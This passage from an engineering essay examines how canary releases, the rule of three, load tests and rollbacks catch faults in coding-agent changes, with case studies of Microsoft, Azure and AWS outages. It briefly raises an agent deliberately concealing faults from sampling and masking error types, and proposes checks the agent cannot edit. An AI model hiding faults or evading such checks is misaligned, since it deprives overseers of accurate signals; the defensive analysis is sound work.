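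Most faults can go undetected even when somebody else writes the checks from the specification, without seeing the code. The 25% detection rate in Konstantinou's experiment is for roughly this arrangement. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that AI-written tests caught at most about 30% of faults in AI-written code, even with a description of the intended behaviour.

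Using a different model for the checks helps only somewhat, because models tend to fail on the same inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, combined programs by majority vote. Groups of three achieved 43% of the improvement they would have achieved if their failures were independent, and groups from a single model achieved less than 30%.

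Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, tested 48 agent-written programs on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes different.

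Having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and two better programs could easily outvote it. When two of the three programs made the same geometric mistake, the majority answer was wrong.

The shop could ask someone who knows its pricing rules to write down a few dozen baskets and their correct totals, in a file that the agent can't edit. Testing a basket of three candles at $6.35 would stop this change before it merged. A rule that nobody thought to include would still go unchecked.

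## Rare failures: how much use it takes to see them

A fault that causes an obvious error every time it occurs can still get past a canary if it doesn't occur while the canary is running. The chance of seeing it depends on how rare the fault is and how many requests the canary handles.

### The chance of seeing at least one failure

If the coding agent's change makes each request fail independently with probability p, then n requests all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

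At 1% exposure, the checkout canary handles 100,000 requests a day. A fault that breaks one request in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing on a given day. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3 million requests, which is 30 days at 1% exposure or about seven hours at full traffic.

| Requests the fault breaks | Chance of appearing in one day at 1% | Time for a 95% chance at 1% | Time for a 95% chance at full traffic |
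|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 3 days | 43 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 30 days | 7 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 300 days | 3 days |

A small canary delays the first failure from a very rare fault but does little to reduce the harm from that failure. A one-in-a-million fault first fails after a million requests on average, and one customer is affected whether those requests arrive over ten days at 1% of traffic or in 2.4 hours at full traffic. If the customer only has to press "pay" again, the shop may as well widen the release quickly and find the fault sooner. But a canary offers almost no protection against a fault that could wipe the order database in a single failure, because the first failure does all the damage.

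### What a clean canary rules out

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a canary with no failures. The usual 95% bound is the failure rate at which the canary would have had only a 5% chance of showing no failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When n is large, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is known as the rule of three.

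Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that nobody has seen yet. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact version for small early trials. By that formula, if none of ten patients has a bad reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

If the checkout canary runs for a day without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. At 10 million requests a day, that means up to about 300 failures a day after full release. The three-hour canary that Spinnaker's manual suggests would handle only 12,500 requests, so even without a failure, the upper bound would be 2,400 failures a day.

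These figures are limits, not forecasts. A harmless change gets the same bound as a slightly faulty one because the bound depends only on the amount of use. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, warns that the rule can overstate the frequency of an unobserved side effect. A team that released nothing until the bound was low enough would hold back many good changes.

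### Faults hidden among ordinary errors

The rule of three applies only if the canary has no failures of the relevant kind. The checkout canary has about 100 errors a day when nothing is wrong, so a fault whose errors look like these has to raise that number noticeably to be detected.

Let b be the normal error rate and d the rise that the fault causes. In n requests, the canary will have about nb normal errors, and chance will typically move that number up or down by about √(nb). The fault adds nd errors. Suppose the shop uses a test at the 5% significance level, which would report a difference for one harmless change in 20, and wants 80% power, meaning that the test catches a rise of this size four times in five. The added errors must then be about 2.8 times the typical chance variation, of which 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Setting nd equal to 2.8√(nb)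 gives

n ≈ 8b/d²

This assumes that the control group is much larger than the canary, so that its error rate is almost exact.

If the agent's change raises the error rate from 0.10% to 0.11%, b is 0.001 and d is 0.0001, so the canary needs about 800,000 requests, or eight days. In that time it would have about 800 normal errors, give or take 28, and the fault would add 80.

The formula divides by the square of d, so a fault half as common takes four times as long to detect. Detecting a one-in-a-million fault would take 8 billion canary requests, or 219 years at 1% exposure.

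A new kind of error message is far easier to spot than a rise in the total error rate, because its normal rate is zero. If the new checkout fails with a message that the old one never produces, a single occurrence is enough to start an investigation. A fault that breaks one request in 10,000 then has a 95% chance of appearing within about seven hours, whereas a test on the total error rate would take eight days and still miss it one time in five. Even if the fault's errors look like a tenth of the normal ones, the canary needs only about a day.

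So the shop should compare errors by type as well as in total. However, a test at the 5% level on each of 100 types would raise about five false alarms for every harmless change. Comparing by type also loses most of its advantage if the agent writes the new checkout to catch every error and report it as "checkout failed".

Drug researchers had to plan for the same problem. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who received an inhaled painkiller. If none of them had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the true rate below 2.4 in 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in that population even without the drug, so they added a control group of similar size and also compared the patients with another 10,000 who had not taken it.

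### Most faults are very rare

Ed Adams examined several years of failure reports for nine of IBM's most widely used software products and worked out how often each fault caused a failure. He published the results in 1984, and Cobb and Mills (1990) reproduce them in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control*.

| How often the fault causes a failure | Share of faults | Share of the failures a typical user sees |
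|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,580 to 5,000 years of use | 61.6% | 2.9% |
| Once in 15.8 to 500 years | 37.0% | 43.3% |
| Once in 1.58 to 5 years | 1.4% | 53.7% |

About a third of the faults were in the rarest class, where each fault caused a failure once in 5,000 years of use. This share was between 31% and 35% in each of the nine products, though the products were very different. If a million computers ran the program, one such fault would still cause about 200 failures a year.

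These results mostly favor correction after release, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first in real use. The few faults a canary finds early are therefore likely to be those that would have affected the most customers. Cobb and Mills used Adams's data to argue for tests drawn at random from expected use. They calculated that such tests would lengthen the time between failures 21 times as effectively as tests designed to cover every path through a program. A canary also removes the need to guess what customers will do.

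But the argument does not account for how serious each failure is. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years matters far more if it publishes every customer's address than if it garbles a receipt. IBM's products were also mature, and newly written AI code may have a different mix of rare and frequent faults.

### Why running software can't show that it is extremely reliable

As a team removes faults, the ones that remain are rarer, so progress slows. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give figures from the testing of a military-style command and control system. Total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures and repairs, and 70 times after 130. Between those two points, the software became 3.6 times as reliable, while total testing time grew almost 12-fold.

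Littlewood and Strigini also calculated the chance that a program with no failures so far will keep running without one. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees the program run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a checkout version that has gone a week without a certain kind of failure has only an even chance of going another week without it.

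An observer who starts with good reasons to trust the software can be more confident in it, but Littlewood and Strigini found that a team's record is weaker evidence than it seems. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If the coding agent has submitted 50 changes and none was dangerous, the chance that the next one is dangerous is still about 2%. At 20 changes a day, that rate would mean a dangerous change every two or three days.

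Even this assumes that the next change resembles the earlier ones, so 50 safe changes to button labels are poor evidence that a change to the payment code will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini thought their assumptions were probably optimistic.

A service's own record also loses some of its value with every change. Littlewood and Strigini argue that after a repair nobody can be sure the program is even as reliable as before, because the repair may have added a worse fault. Adams found that attempts to fix earlier failures had introduced most of the faults behind the failures he traced. If the shop releases 20 new versions a day, each handles about 500,000 requests before the next replaces it. The shop can use evidence from earlier versions only for behaviour that the new change could not have affected.

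The gap can become very large for aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a program that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At exactly that rate, engineers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for a single failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even at a similar rate, one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of a failure over 30 years.

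An online shop that tolerates 10,000 failed requests a day doesn't need such reliability in most of its code, but it may need something close to it for the worst outcomes. Suppose a leak of every saved card would ruin the company, and the shop wants 95% confidence that the chance of a leak is below 1% a year. By the rule of three, it would have to run the same version at full traffic for 300 years without a leak.

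A company can catch more dangerous faults by combining safeguards. An automated reviewer and a canary release that each miss one dangerous fault in 100 would together miss only one in 10,000 if their misses were independent. But a fault that needs an unusual combination of conditions is hard for both to find, so the actual share missed may be higher.

Butler and Finelli show why experience may not reveal that a team was wrong to assume two programs fail independently. In their example, each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail together once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, a team could test them for 100 years and would probably see no joint failure.

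Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can't set a low enough bound on the failure rate of software such as avionics. The problem also affects other kinds of analysis. In the talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) said the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents are sufficiently improbable are "so often wrong".

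The surrounding system can be designed so that no complex program has to be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear plants, under which engineers could never assume that safety software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, so the plant needed separate protection. The shop could put a small, separate program between the checkout and the card companies that blocks any charge above the basket's total and any second charge for the same order. The program would be small enough for a person to read in full, and the agent should not be able to edit it.

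### When requests fail together

The calculations so far assume that each request has an independent chance of triggering the fault. But the fault often depends on the customer, device, region or date, so many requests fail together.

Suppose the new checkout fails for anyone whose surname contains an unusual character. A purchase takes five requests, so the canary's 100,000 requests come from about 20,000 customers. Because the failure depends on the customer, n is 20,000 rather than 100,000. The shop has 2 million customers a day at full traffic, so even after a day without failures at 1% of traffic, a full release could leave up to about 300 customers a day unable to buy anything. They would have 1,500 failed requests between them, compared with the limit of 300 calculated by treating each request as independent.

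Running the canary for longer may not add much evidence about a fault that depends on a customer's surname. The flag keeps the same customers in the canary, so some of the second day's requests come from people whose surnames caused no trouble on the first day. Raising the canary to 2% brings in new customers. A fault that depends on the date is more likely to appear in a longer canary than in a larger one. If the checkout fails on the last day of each month, a canary that runs from the 3rd to the 10th can handle 800,000 requests at 1% without a failure, and adding more customers on those days would not reveal the fault.

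Clustering also makes a rise in ordinary errors harder to detect. If every customer who gets an error retries until they have had five, errors arrive in groups of five and the total varies more by chance. The canary then needs five times as many requests, so detecting the rise from 0.10% to 0.11% would take 40 days instead of eight.

The shop can apply the rule of three separately to each group that matters, as the drug-safety review recommends for patients of different ages and sexes. If one request in 1,000 comes from someone paying in Swiss francs, the canary receives about 100 of these a day. After a day with no failures, the upper bound on that group's failure rate is 3%, a thousand times the bound for all requests together. KL and colleagues report a similar problem at Meta, where the health checks on one service can hide a regression in requests that only certain other services make.

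Google advises running a canary for longer when requests are varied than when they are similar. It also warns that a canary run off-peak will probably miss performance faults, because these usually appear only under heavy load.

Sampling also assumes that a fault does not depend on whether anyone is observing it, and deliberate concealment would break that assumption.

### Making rare conditions happen

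A rare failure usually needs both an unusual condition and code that handles it badly. Suppose the payment provider stalls on one request in a million, and the new checkout charges the customer twice whenever that happens. The shop would need 3 million requests for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. If an engineer deliberately makes the provider's test system stall, one request is enough. The usual ways of dealing with rare faults all try to save time similarly, most of them before release.

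The simplest way to see rare failures sooner is to choose unusual users for the canary. If the shop put half of its Swiss-franc customers in the canary, it would receive about 5,000 of their requests a day instead of 100, and a day without failures would lower the upper bound on that group's failure rate from 3% to 0.06%. The whole canary would grow by only about 5%. The health check would have to compare those customers with the Swiss-franc customers outside the canary.

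These customers, however, would meet faulty changes far more often than anyone else, and somebody has to know which groups matter. It would help to count how often the canary has run each new branch of the code. The shop could then widen the release only after every branch has run, say, 1,000 times. If a branch runs only when the provider stalls, the count would show that the canary has not tested it.

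Replaying saved traffic can provide far more requests than a canary. If the shop replayed a month of requests through the new version and found no unexplained differences from the old responses, it would have 300 million clean requests, enough to put an upper bound of one in 100 million on the failure rate under the same conditions. Replaying the same requests again would add little. The saved requests also can't test conditions that didn't arise that month or features that didn't exist yet. The replay must not charge anyone, so it has to use a stand-in for the payment provider, which may never stall as the real one can.

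In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause failures around the program, for example by cutting its connection to a database, filling a disk or delaying the payment provider's reply. This works well for conditions that somebody has thought of. With 30 possible failures to inject, the shop could test each one alone in 30 runs and every pair in another 435. A fault that appears only when four of them happen at once could be in any of 27,405 combinations, and the timing of each failure may matter too.

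Simulation testing can search many of those combinations. Engineers run the service with a simulated clock, network and database, and a random-number generator determines which messages arrive late and which machines crash. If a run fails, they can repeat it exactly by starting the generator from the same number. Simulated time can also pass much faster than real time.

Butler and Finelli's calculations show how much speed can help. If each test took a tenth of a second, a flight controller that receives ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing to meet their standard, but a system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years. They doubted that many real systems would benefit so much, partly because a tester has to decide whether each answer is correct, which can take longer than producing it. In the double-charge example, the simulation would not reveal the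 fault unless somebody had written a check that each customer pays once.

Fault injection and simulation can't give an upper bound like 3/n for production, because that bound requires a sample that resembles real use. These methods are useful because their samples differ from real use. Littlewood and Strigini regarded stress testing as a good way to find faults but a poor way to measure reliability. A million simulated days without a failure would be reassuring, but the shop couldn't use them to estimate failures per day in production.

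A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including those that no customer will send for 5,000 years. Cobb and Mills believed that ordinary engineers could write proofs for large programs. One of their examples is the 63,000 lines of code in IBM's Wheelwriter typewriter. Its developers argued logically that each part met its specification, and they inspected one another's work. After more than six years of use by millions of people, nobody had reported a failure. But a typewriter has to handle fewer unexpected situations than an online checkout, and some users may not have reported failures.

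Littlewood and Strigini raised two objections to relying on proofs. The first is that a proof can contain mistakes. They expected better techniques to reduce these, and computer checking has since made them much less of a worry. The second, more basic objection is that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. For example, the agent might prove that the checkout never sends a second charge unless the first one failed. If the payment provider sometimes reports a failure and then completes the charge anyway, customers will still pay twice.

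## Slow failures and dormant defects

A rare fault is as likely to cause a failure on the first day as on the hundredth. Other faults are almost certain to cause trouble, but only later. Some do damage gradually, such as a memory leak, a table that fills up, or a bug that corrupts a few more customer records each day. Others are dormant defects, which cause no failure until the load, the date or a configuration changes.

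Engineers can find a gradual fault early if they measure what is building up, because the build-up starts on the first day. A dormant defect has no symptoms until certain conditions occur, so a longer bake time helps only if those conditions occur during it.

### A memory leak in the checkout service

Suppose the coding agent's new checkout fails to release 2 kilobytes of memory after each request. Each of the shop's 300 machines handles about 33,000 requests a day, so it loses about 67 megabytes a day. If a machine has 8 gigabytes of memory and normally uses 5, it runs out after 45 days.

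After a one-day bake time, memory use has risen by only 1.3%. A health check that fails any machine using more than 80% of its memory would keep passing the machines that received this change for three weeks. Response times and errors stay normal too, because a program with 2 gigabytes to spare is about as fast as one with 3. Machines that received the change on the same day run out of memory at about the same time. If the rollout took five days, the first machines fail about five days before the last, which gives the shop some warning.

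Frequent deployment can hide the leak completely, because each deployment restarts the program and frees its memory. If the shop deploys once a week, the leak never grows beyond about 470 megabytes, and at 20 deployments a day it stays below 4 megabytes.

The leak becomes a problem when deployments stop. Suppose the agent introduced it on 1 September, and the shop stops deploying on 15 November to avoid disruption during its busiest weeks. With twice the usual traffic, the machines run out of memory around 7 December. By then, nobody has deployed for three weeks, and about 1,500 changes have followed the faulty one. Rolling back to the previous version would help only by restarting the machines, because that version has the same leak.

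Restarts don't help if the build-up is in a database. The new checkout might add a row to a table for every request and number the rows with a 32-bit integer, a common format with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. At 10 million rows a day, the numbers run out after 215 days. Every request succeeds until then, and afterwards every attempt to add a row fails.

Corrupted data can build up without causing an error. Suppose the new checkout saves the customer's address again with each order and cuts it off after 40 characters. The shop takes 2 million orders a day, and if 1% have longer addresses, the bug damages up to 20,000 addresses a day. The first sign might be parcels that come back a week later, when as many as 140,000 addresses are already wrong.

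### Code that works until conditions change

The simplest dormant defects depend on the date. If the new checkout calculates the end of a one-year guarantee by adding one to the year, an order placed on 29 February 2028 gets a guarantee that ends on 29 February 2029, a date that doesn't exist. Code merged in December 2026 could handle about 4.5 billion requests correctly, fail on every order on 29 February 2028, and work again the next day.

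Other defects appear only with certain configurations or data. In both the CrowdStrike crash and Google Cloud's June 2025 outage, the faulty code had finished rolling out before it received the input it couldn't handle.

Defects that depend on load often involve locks. A lock lets one process at a time use a piece of shared data while the others wait. If every request holds the same lock for a fifth of a millisecond, a server can handle at most 5,000 requests a second, however powerful it is. A server too small to handle more than 4,000 will never reach that limit, even in a severe load test.

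A server with twice as many cores (the parts of a processor that work in parallel) could handle 8,000 without the lock. Above 5,000, requests queue for the lock, and the queue can grow until the server stops responding. The change would pass a load test on the small server and then run without trouble for months on the large one, as long as traffic stayed below 5,000. A defect of roughly this kind caused the Microsoft outage of November 2026.

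### Microsoft 365, 12–13 November 2026

Microsoft 365, a package of online office software, includes Exchange Online for email and calendars and Teams for messages and meetings. Users' requests reach these services through network gateway servers. In July 2026, Microsoft updated those servers to fix an earlier problem. According to Microsoft's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the staged rollout took several weeks and revealed no problems. The update then ran worldwide, for more than three months in all.

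The update contained a defect that made processes compete for a lock inside Windows. Under enough load, this used up a server's processor time and memory. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) reports that Microsoft had load-tested mainly on weaker machines with fewer cores, but the problem was worse on newer machines with more cores. In its final report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) said the defect affected only a configuration that Exchange Online uses, so the standard version of Windows didn't have it.

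On 12 November, planned maintenance had reduced the gateways' capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the gateways that serve Exchange Online, and North American traffic was at its daily peak. The preliminary report had attributed the missing capacity, almost 14% of the servers, to an unrelated issue from the day before. The correction makes the failure look more preventable, because a company can test how its servers perform during maintenance it schedules. Microsoft concluded that the three conditions together were within normal operating limits and would have caused no harm without the defect.

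Teams had switched gateways about 15 hours earlier because of a separate failure, and isolated servers in some regions began to fail during those hours. These failures were some warning, but any large fleet has a few failing servers, and these apparently didn't reveal the cause.

Users began to lose service at 16:20 UTC. Whenever a server stopped responding, the traffic system redirected its users to healthy servers, which pushed those closer to the same failure. Within two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive. Microsoft divides its infrastructure into capacity units to keep failures from spreading, but Information Age reports that a separate issue stopped this safeguard from working, and the outage became global.

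The checkout service could fail in the same way. Suppose each of its 300 machines handles one request a second at the daily peak, and a dormant defect freezes any machine that receives more than 1.5. If the shop takes 42 machines out for maintenance, the others handle 1.16 each. A sale that brings 25% more traffic raises this to 1.45, which is still safe. But if nine more machines fail, the remaining 249 receive slightly more than 1.5 each. They start to freeze, and each frozen machine adds to the load on the rest.

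Recovering from this state is harder than entering it. If ten machines restart while customers are still sending 375 requests a second, each machine receives about 37 a second and freezes again. The shop has to turn most customers away until about 250 machines are ready.

Microsoft's engineers had the same difficulty and took three hours to establish that the extra load came from missing servers, not more users. Restarted servers failed again as soon as they received traffic, and the automated recovery system couldn't handle so many failures at once.

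*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, as saying that because the defect was several months old, "our normal rollback, flighting, and feature flags were unable to quickly revert the change". Flighting is Microsoft's word for releasing a change to selected groups first. Lamanna's statement doesn't explain why each method failed, but one likely reason is that returning the servers to their June version would also have removed every update since then. If the July change ever had a flag, engineers may have deleted it after the rollout, which is normally good practice.

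The engineers therefore had to fix forward, repairing the fault with a new change instead of returning to the old version. They wrote an update that restored the earlier behaviour of the Windows code and applied it to one group of servers at a time. Writing and deploying it took about 15 hours, according to Slashdot. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the impact ended at 16:10 UTC on 13 November, 23 hours and 50 minutes after it began. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) reports that some emails never reached their recipients.

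In a statement quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*, Microsoft said the incident was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". Microsoft made the statement on 13 November, before either incident report, and the statement doesn't mention who or what wrote the July update.

### Azure and AWS, October 2025

The Azure Front Door outage of 29 October 2025 also involved a dormant defect, but its trigger was configuration data that Microsoft could withdraw. Microsoft's notice from the time, *MO1181369* (2025), puts the outage at 15:45 to 00:05 UTC. According to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*, engineers blocked further configuration changes and, at 17:40, began to restore the last configuration known to work. Recovery still took almost six and a half hours more, as Microsoft restored the system in phases to keep it stable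 and engineers had to recover some machines by hand.

In an early explanation, reposted in Magna5's *Microsoft 365 Outage*, Microsoft blamed a software defect that had let a faulty configuration bypass the safety checks. But paddo later blamed the mix of control system versions, which no Azure test had covered.

The AWS outage of 19–20 October 2025 began in DynamoDB, a database service, and depended on timing. AWS used an automated system to update DynamoDB's entry in DNS, the directory that programs use to find a service's network address. According to paddo, one copy of this system stalled while a second applied a newer plan. The first copy then resumed and applied its old plan, and the second, while cleaning up, deleted the record that had just gone live, so programs could no longer find DynamoDB.

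DynamoDB was down for almost three hours, and the effects on AWS's rented machines and on Lambda, its service for running small programs, lasted about 14 hours. The fault was a race condition, meaning that the result depended on which process acted first. A canary would have exposed it only if one copy had stalled for the wrong length of time while the canary was running.

### What the outages show about AI-written code

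All three outages are evidence that a serious fault can stay hidden during a rollout. Microsoft's July update passed every stage of its release and then ran worldwide for three months before the fault showed, far longer than any company could wait before accepting a change. Staged rollout has this limit whether a person or a coding agent wrote the code.

These three famous outages don't show that AI-written code has more dormant defects than human-written code. Microsoft ruled out AI in the November outage, and paddo doesn't link either of the October outages to AI-written code. Comparing the two kinds of code would require counting their dormant defects, most of which are unknown until they cause trouble.

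They also don't show that closer review would have prevented the failures, since the July update had already passed an ordinary review. Still, reading the code can catch some of these faults earlier than a canary can, because the mistake is there from the first day. A reviewer who sees that the checkout code adds one to the year might think of leap days, but a canary can't reveal the error before February 2028. This is a reason to examine code before merge, though not necessarily to have a person do it, since automated reviewers can look for such mistakes too.

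Even if AI-written code is no worse than human-written code, merging more changes adds more dormant defects. Suppose one change in 2,000 contains a serious one. A team that merges 20 changes a day adds between three and four such defects a year, and one that merges 200 adds about 36. They accumulate because nobody withdraws a change that seems to work. More frequent changes to configuration and traffic may also create more chances to trigger them.

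### Testing for load and measuring trends

Microsoft could probably have found its defect with a load test on the kind of hardware it used in production. The test would have needed the right configuration and enough traffic, but nothing unusual, since Microsoft considered the three conditions normal. A useful rule would be to test each important change at the daily peak, with the usual share of machines out for maintenance and the extra traffic expected if a neighbouring system failed.

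The shop can do part of this with its canary. If it sends the canary's 1% of traffic to two machines instead of three, each handles 50% more than usual. At the daily peak, that is 1.5 requests a second per machine, the level at which the imaginary defect freezes a machine, so a slightly larger increase would reveal it. The test would affect only 1% of customers, but it wouldn't show how the shared database performs under more load, because the total traffic stays the same.

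To catch gradual faults, the shop can check how fast a measurement is changing as well as its current value. Suppose hourly readings of a machine's memory use vary randomly by about 50 megabytes. If the shop fits a straight line to a day of readings from each of three canary machines, the average slope is uncertain by about 20 megabytes a day. The leak of 67 megabytes a day would stand out clearly, six weeks before the machines ran out of memory.

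The canary machines would have to run all day without a restart, even if the shop deployed other versions elsewhere. The shop should also compare them with freshly started machines on the old version, as Netflix does. With only three such machines, the uncertainty in the difference grows to about 29 megabytes a day, so the leak is still visible but less obvious.

The shop could then reject any change that would exhaust a resource within a year. To catch the table that runs out of row numbers, the check would have to scale the canary's rate up to full exposure. At 1% exposure the row numbers would last 59 years, so a check that only extended the canary's trend would pass the change. At full exposure the rate is 100 times higher, and the row numbers would last 215 days.

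Somebody has to decide which resources to track, and no trend check can find a dormant defect. Microsoft would not have foreseen the November problem from a smooth line of memory readings between August and October.

### Watching risky changes for longer

A company can't give every change a bake time of 45 days, because at 20 changes a day, 900 would be waiting at once. It could instead keep the long bake time for the kinds of change most likely to cause slow failures, such as those that manage memory, use locks, add database tables or rewrite stored data.

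Longer observation doesn't have to delay the release. The shop could release a risky change to everyone on the normal schedule but leave three machines running that version for two weeks without a restart. The leak would grow to more than 900 megabytes on those machines, while frequent deployments would keep it small everywhere else. The shop would learn about the leak before its holiday pause in deployments, though the three machines would miss any security fixes released during those two weeks.

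Stored data needs a different check. A nightly comparison of saved addresses with the previous day's copy could reveal that thousands had become shorter. If the shop ran this comparison during the canary, when the bug would damage up to 200 addresses a day, it could stop the rollout before most of the harm was done.

### Keeping an off switch for old changes

After the outage, Microsoft declared an internal "Code Red" and set a goal of fixing large disruptions worldwide within an hour, according to Netzwoche's *Microsoft ruft nach M365-Ausfall "Code Red" aus* (2026). Engineers are unlikely to write, test and deploy a Windows repair that quickly. If the defect is in a change that is months old, they would need a rollback method that is already in place.

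Teams can keep an off switch for risky infrastructure changes long after the rollout ends. paddo points out that engineers have to build the switch beforehand, because adding one during an outage requires the deployment they are trying to avoid. A switch might have saved Microsoft much of the 15 hours it spent on the repair, though engineers would still have had to identify the July change as the cause, restart the frozen servers and hold back traffic until enough of them were ready.

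Keeping switches conflicts with the advice to delete old flags, which is given because unused code can break unnoticed, as Power Peg did at Knight. The shop could keep the old code in use by running it permanently on three of its 300 machines. Those machines would also be a control group, so a gradual fault in the new code would show as a growing difference between them and the rest. This is too much work for a new button, but it may be worth doing for a change to memory management or to the code that receives every request.

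### Stopping a failure from spreading

Some dormant defects will get past all of this, so limiting how far a failure can spread also matters. The shop could divide its 300 machines into six groups of 50, each serving a fixed set of customers. If too many machines in one group freeze, a sixth of customers lose the checkout and the other five groups keep working. But a group that runs short of capacity can't use machines from the others, so the shop needs more spare machines in each. Separate groups don't help with a leap-day error, which would affect all six at once.

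Machines can also refuse work before they become overloaded. In the earlier example, 249 machines received 375 requests a second in total, and each started to freeze at 1.5 requests a second. If each machine refused anything above 1.4, the shop would turn away about 7% of requests and serve the rest. This protects against an unknown dormant defect, provided the limit is below the load that triggers it. The shop can set the limit no higher than the load at which it has tested its machines.

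These safeguards need testing as well. Microsoft's capacity units didn't contain the failure. The shop could shut down one of its six groups at a quiet hour and check that traffic to the other five stays the same.

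## What rollback restores and what it leaves changed

Limiting how far a failure spreads gives the shop time, but somebody still has to remove the fault. Engineers often call any way of removing it a rollback, but there are four ways, and they restore different things.

### Four ways to undo a change

Turning off a feature flag is the quickest way to roll back a change. *The safety of speed* (2026), by the customer-service software company Intercom, reports that this takes the company less than 60 seconds. Turning off the flag restores only the behaviour behind it, and only if the old code still works.

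Rolling back a version restores the whole previous program. Intercom keeps earlier releases on its machines, so it doesn't have to rebuild them. If an important measurement drops right after a deployment, Intercom's system automatically returns to the release that was running 20 minutes before. Intercom deploys about 20 times an hour, so the rollback removes six or seven releases at once. If a fault takes half an hour to show, the release from 20 minutes before will contain it too.

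Rollbacks also need practice. Hilton advises teams that haven't rolled back for a few weeks to do a rollback when nothing is wrong, because they may find that the rollback itself is broken.

A rollback leaves the faulty code in the repository, so the next deployment would bring it back, after about three minutes at Intercom's pace. Intercom therefore blocks further releases after a manual rollback while engineers remove the code. They can do this with a revert, a new change that undoes the faulty one and keeps everything else. A revert must go through the pipeline like any other change, and at Intercom the average time from merge to production is 12 minutes. Reverting is simple only if nothing merged later depends on the faulty change.

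Fixing forward creates a version that nobody has run before instead of restoring an earlier state, and somebody has to understand the fault first. In November 2026, writing and deploying the repair took Microsoft about 15 hours. Hilton generally advises against fixing forward because engineers make mistakes under pressure, and Google has often seen a hurried fix fail or make things worse. A coding agent might make fewer mistakes under pressure, but a quick fix would still take the service further from the last version known to work, which is Hilton's other objection.

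A rollback can work before anyone knows the cause of an outage, which is especially useful if nobody has read the code. An O'Reilly article calls rollback a generic mitigation, meaning an action that helps in many kinds of outage.

### Detection, decision and execution

The time to correct a fault is the time it takes to detect the problem, decide what to do, and do it. Conference slides published by USENIX (2016) divide it similarly, but their middle part is the time it takes to get the right engineer involved.

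Suppose the agent's change breaks every checkout request, detection takes three minutes, and the engineer on duty needs seven more to decide. The table adds a plausible time to carry out each kind of correction. For simplicity, it assumes requests keep failing at the same rate until the correction is complete.

| Correction | Time to carry out | Failed requests at 1% exposure | Failed requests at full exposure |
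|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the flag | 1 minute | 760 | 76,000 |
| Roll back the version | 15 minutes | 1,700 | 174,000 |
| Revert the change | 30 minutes | 2,800 | 278,000 |
| Fix forward | 2.5 hours | 11,100 | 1.1 million |

With a flag, detection and decision take 10 of the 11 minutes, so a faster flag would save at most one minute. If an automatic system decided immediately, the total would fall to four minutes, and the number of failed requests at full exposure would fall to about 28,000.

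A canary at 1% exposure reduces the damage from subtle faults by a factor of less than 100, because they take longer to detect at low exposure. A change that raises the error rate from 0.1% to 0.5% might take an hour to detect at 1% exposure and five minutes at full exposure. If the shop then needs ten minutes to decide and turn off the flag, the fault causes about 19 extra failures with the canary and 417 without it, a factor of about 20.

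Slack has published some evidence that automatic rollback decisions help. In mid-2023, its changes triggered 73% of the incidents that affected customers, according to Slack's *Deploy Safety*. Customers said interruptions became more disruptive after about ten minutes, so Slack aimed to detect and correct faulty deployments within ten minutes automatically, or 20 manually. At first, automatic alerts told engineers about problems, and the engineers handled the rollback. The hours of customer impact peaked between February and April 2024, and Slack introduced automatic rollbacks that April. By January 2025, those hours had fallen 90% from the peak.

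Comparing the result with the worst quarter exaggerates the improvement, and Slack was running many other safety projects at the same time. But Slack found that engineers put off using unfamiliar rollback tools because they feared making things worse, and it had to train some groups repeatedly with the message "Just roll back!" An automatic system avoids this hesitation.

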